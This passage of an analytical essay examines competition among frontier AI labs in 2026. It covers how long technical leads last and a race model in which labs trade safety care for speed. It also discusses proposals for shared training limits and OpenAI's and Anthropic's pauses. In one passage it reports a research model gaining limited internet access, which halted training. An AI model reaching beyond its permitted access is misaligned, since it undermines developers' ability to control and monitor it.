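| Open-weight models, behind the best closed models | about four months |
| Chinese developers, behind the frontier (Evans, February 2026) | about six months |
| Anthropic's doubling of pace, behind OpenAI's | about a year |
| Half of a developer's technical lead disappearing | 12 to 17 months |

The first figure mostly reflects when companies choose to publish. A lab with a model nearly ready can release it early when a competitor releases one, so a gap of a week doesn't mean the lab copied anything in that time. The last two rows are better evidence about technology, and they suggest that a real advance keeps a lab ahead for around a year.

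Evans wrote in February 2026 that the leading labs overtook one another every few weeks, and that he knew of no way for one to gain a lead that the others could never match. Narayanan and Kapur consider a sudden leap to dominance through self-improvement "highly implausible". They observe that the labs adopted larger models, longer reasoning and reinforcement learning at nearly the same time.

Narayanan and Kapur's argument is strongest against a sudden leap, but a lead could also become permanent gradually. In the second row of the model's table, the gap grows by 20 percent a year and no single year looks exceptional. OpenAI's and Anthropic's accelerations also came a year apart, which suggests that the labs have been less closely in step than Narayanan and Kapur think.

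Public rankings also leave out unreleased models. In April 2026, Anthropic declined to release its Mythos model publicly because it was too good at finding weaknesses in software. OpenAI's model at 0.732 is also internal. Two labs might release equally good products while one of them used a much better model for its own research. Outsiders would see the effect only later, when that lab's released models became better than the other's. That hadn't clearly happened by December 2026, but the acceleration at both labs is less than about a year old, and an ordinary lead lasts roughly that long anyway.

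### Learning from users

The loop could also involve customers, who play little part in recursive self-improvement. Evans thought a breakthrough in continuous learning might create a network effect. Each new user would help improve the model for everyone, and the better model would attract more users.

This would make the network term, now close to zero, matter again in the switching condition, but only if lessons from one customer helped others. An agent that learns how one wholesaler handles its invoices becomes harder for that wholesaler to replace, but no more useful to anyone else. Many businesses would also refuse to let a lab pass on what it had learned from their files.

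The size of the effect depends on how quickly the gains from extra use shrink. Suppose each doubling of use adds one point of quality. A lab with eight times as many users as its rival is then three points ahead. If use of both labs' products doubles, each gains a point and the lead stays at three, so the lead grows only if the better product also wins a larger share of users.

It is also not obvious which lab would benefit most. ChatGPT has by far the most users, but Evans doubts that light, occasional use produces much useful data. Anthropic has fewer customers, but many of them use its agents for long programming tasks, where a test often shows whether the answer worked. Evans warns that nobody can plan for such a breakthrough.

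### What fear of a closing window does

A lab has to decide how fast to go before anyone knows whether leads will compound, so what it believes about this matters as well as what is true. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models the problem mathematically as a competition between teams to build the first powerful AI.

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, each team has some level of capability and chooses how much care to take, from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus care finishes first. The winner's level of care is the probability that its AI is safe. An unsafe AI causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. A team values its own safe success at 1 and a rival's at 1 − e. They call e "enmity", but it can also represent how much a lab expects to lose by coming second. In that reading, e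 is close to 1 for a lab that expects permanent exclusion and close to 0 for one that expects another window.

Suppose that there are two teams, and both know that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader takes care k, the follower can win only by taking slightly less than k − Δ. Winning that way is worth about k − Δ to it, and losing is worth (1 − e)k. It therefore cuts corners to win if

k − Δ > (1 − e)k, which rearranges to k > Δ/e

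The most care that the leader can take without tempting the follower is Δ/e, or full care if that exceeds 1.

| Leader's advantage (Δ) | Loss from coming second (e) | Leader's care | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 40% |

The percentages illustrate the logic and are not forecasts. Real labs compete in many races, and a good deal of safety work doesn't cause an equal loss of speed. But in the model, the danger is greatest when the lead is small and the prize seems permanent. A wide lead is safer because the leader has time to spare. The position of the leading labs at the end of 2026 looks uncomfortably like the most dangerous case.

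Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that teams in their model take more risks when they know more about one another's capabilities, which is a reason to worry about openness. Pachocki admits that OpenAI's loss figures show competitors more clearly where it stands, but thinks the need for shared safety measures matters more. He proposes common limits under which no lab would train past a given loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

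A common limit would remove the main disadvantage of caution, since no lab would lose its place by waiting, but it would also be tempting to break. In the model, if both teams promise full care, the follower gains by cheating whenever e is larger than the lead, Δ. With a lead of 0.2 and an e of 1, cheating is worth nearly 0.8 to the follower and keeping its promise is worth nothing. The labs would therefore need some way to check on one another, and loss figures that can't be compared between labs would be a poor basis for doing so.

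Anthropic reasons similarly. In June it supported a pause only if several well-resourced labs in several countries stopped under the same conditions, according to Fortune (2026). Parameter reports that Anthropic argued a slowdown could increase the danger if it let less careful competitors catch up. An expert quoted by Scientific American doubted that rivals would ever agree, and said "Elon Musk would never slow down." Sceptics suspected a business motive because Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public only days before calling for a pause.

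### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its work twice in 2026. In August it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not meet the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.

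The delays didn't visibly set back OpenAI's research. Mowshowitz describes a huge improvement in pretraining from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2, and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the unreleased model. The commercial cost is harder to judge. OpenAI's run rate was flat that autumn, although ChatGPT was gaining users quickly. A flagship model in October might have helped, but one with known faults might also have driven customers away.

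Anthropic, by contrast, dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally in February 2026. This gave it more freedom in November, when it decided that it had met its threshold for accelerating research. Zinner explains that under its current policy, the company plans to record all critical development work, use AI to watch for security threats and test its models' alignment more systematically. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but says that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Nobody outside the company can say whether the old commitments would have forced it to stop, so dropping them may have saved it several months of progress or none. Dropping the commitments had no obvious effect on sales, which grew about ninefold between the end of 2025 and October 2026.

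These cases fit the race model only loosely. The model implies that the leader should have more time for caution, but OpenAI paused when it was behind in revenue, and Anthropic announced that it would carry on when it was well ahead in revenue. However, OpenAI was responding to particular faults in its models, and Anthropic may not consider itself ahead in research. OpenAI's pause still shows that a lab under heavy competitive pressure will sometimes accept a short delay.

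A long delay would be different. Zhang and colleagues' figures for buyers who are free to leave can be used to estimate roughly how much market share a lab would keep if its models stopped improving while its rivals' kept improving.

| Length of delay | Share kept at rivals' recent pace | Share kept if rivals improve twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 92% | 84% |
| Six weeks | 72% | 52% |
| Six months | 24% | 6% |

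OpenAI's actual loss was probably smaller than the table implies. Many of its customers can't switch as easily as those on OpenRouter, and its researchers could prepare new experiments while training was paused. During a six-month pause, however, the researchers would run out of experiments to prepare, large contracts would come up for renewal, and staff and investors might begin to leave. The lab would also still be paying for most of its computing capacity.

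Whether a lab could recover from that depends on the same comparison between h and d. Suppose a delay leaves it one point behind an otherwise equal rival. If gaps shrink by 20 percent a year, it is a third of a point behind after five years. If they grow by 20 percent a year, it is two and a half points behind. The two cases would look much the same in the first few months after the pause, so we can't tell from OpenAI's quick return in November which case applies.
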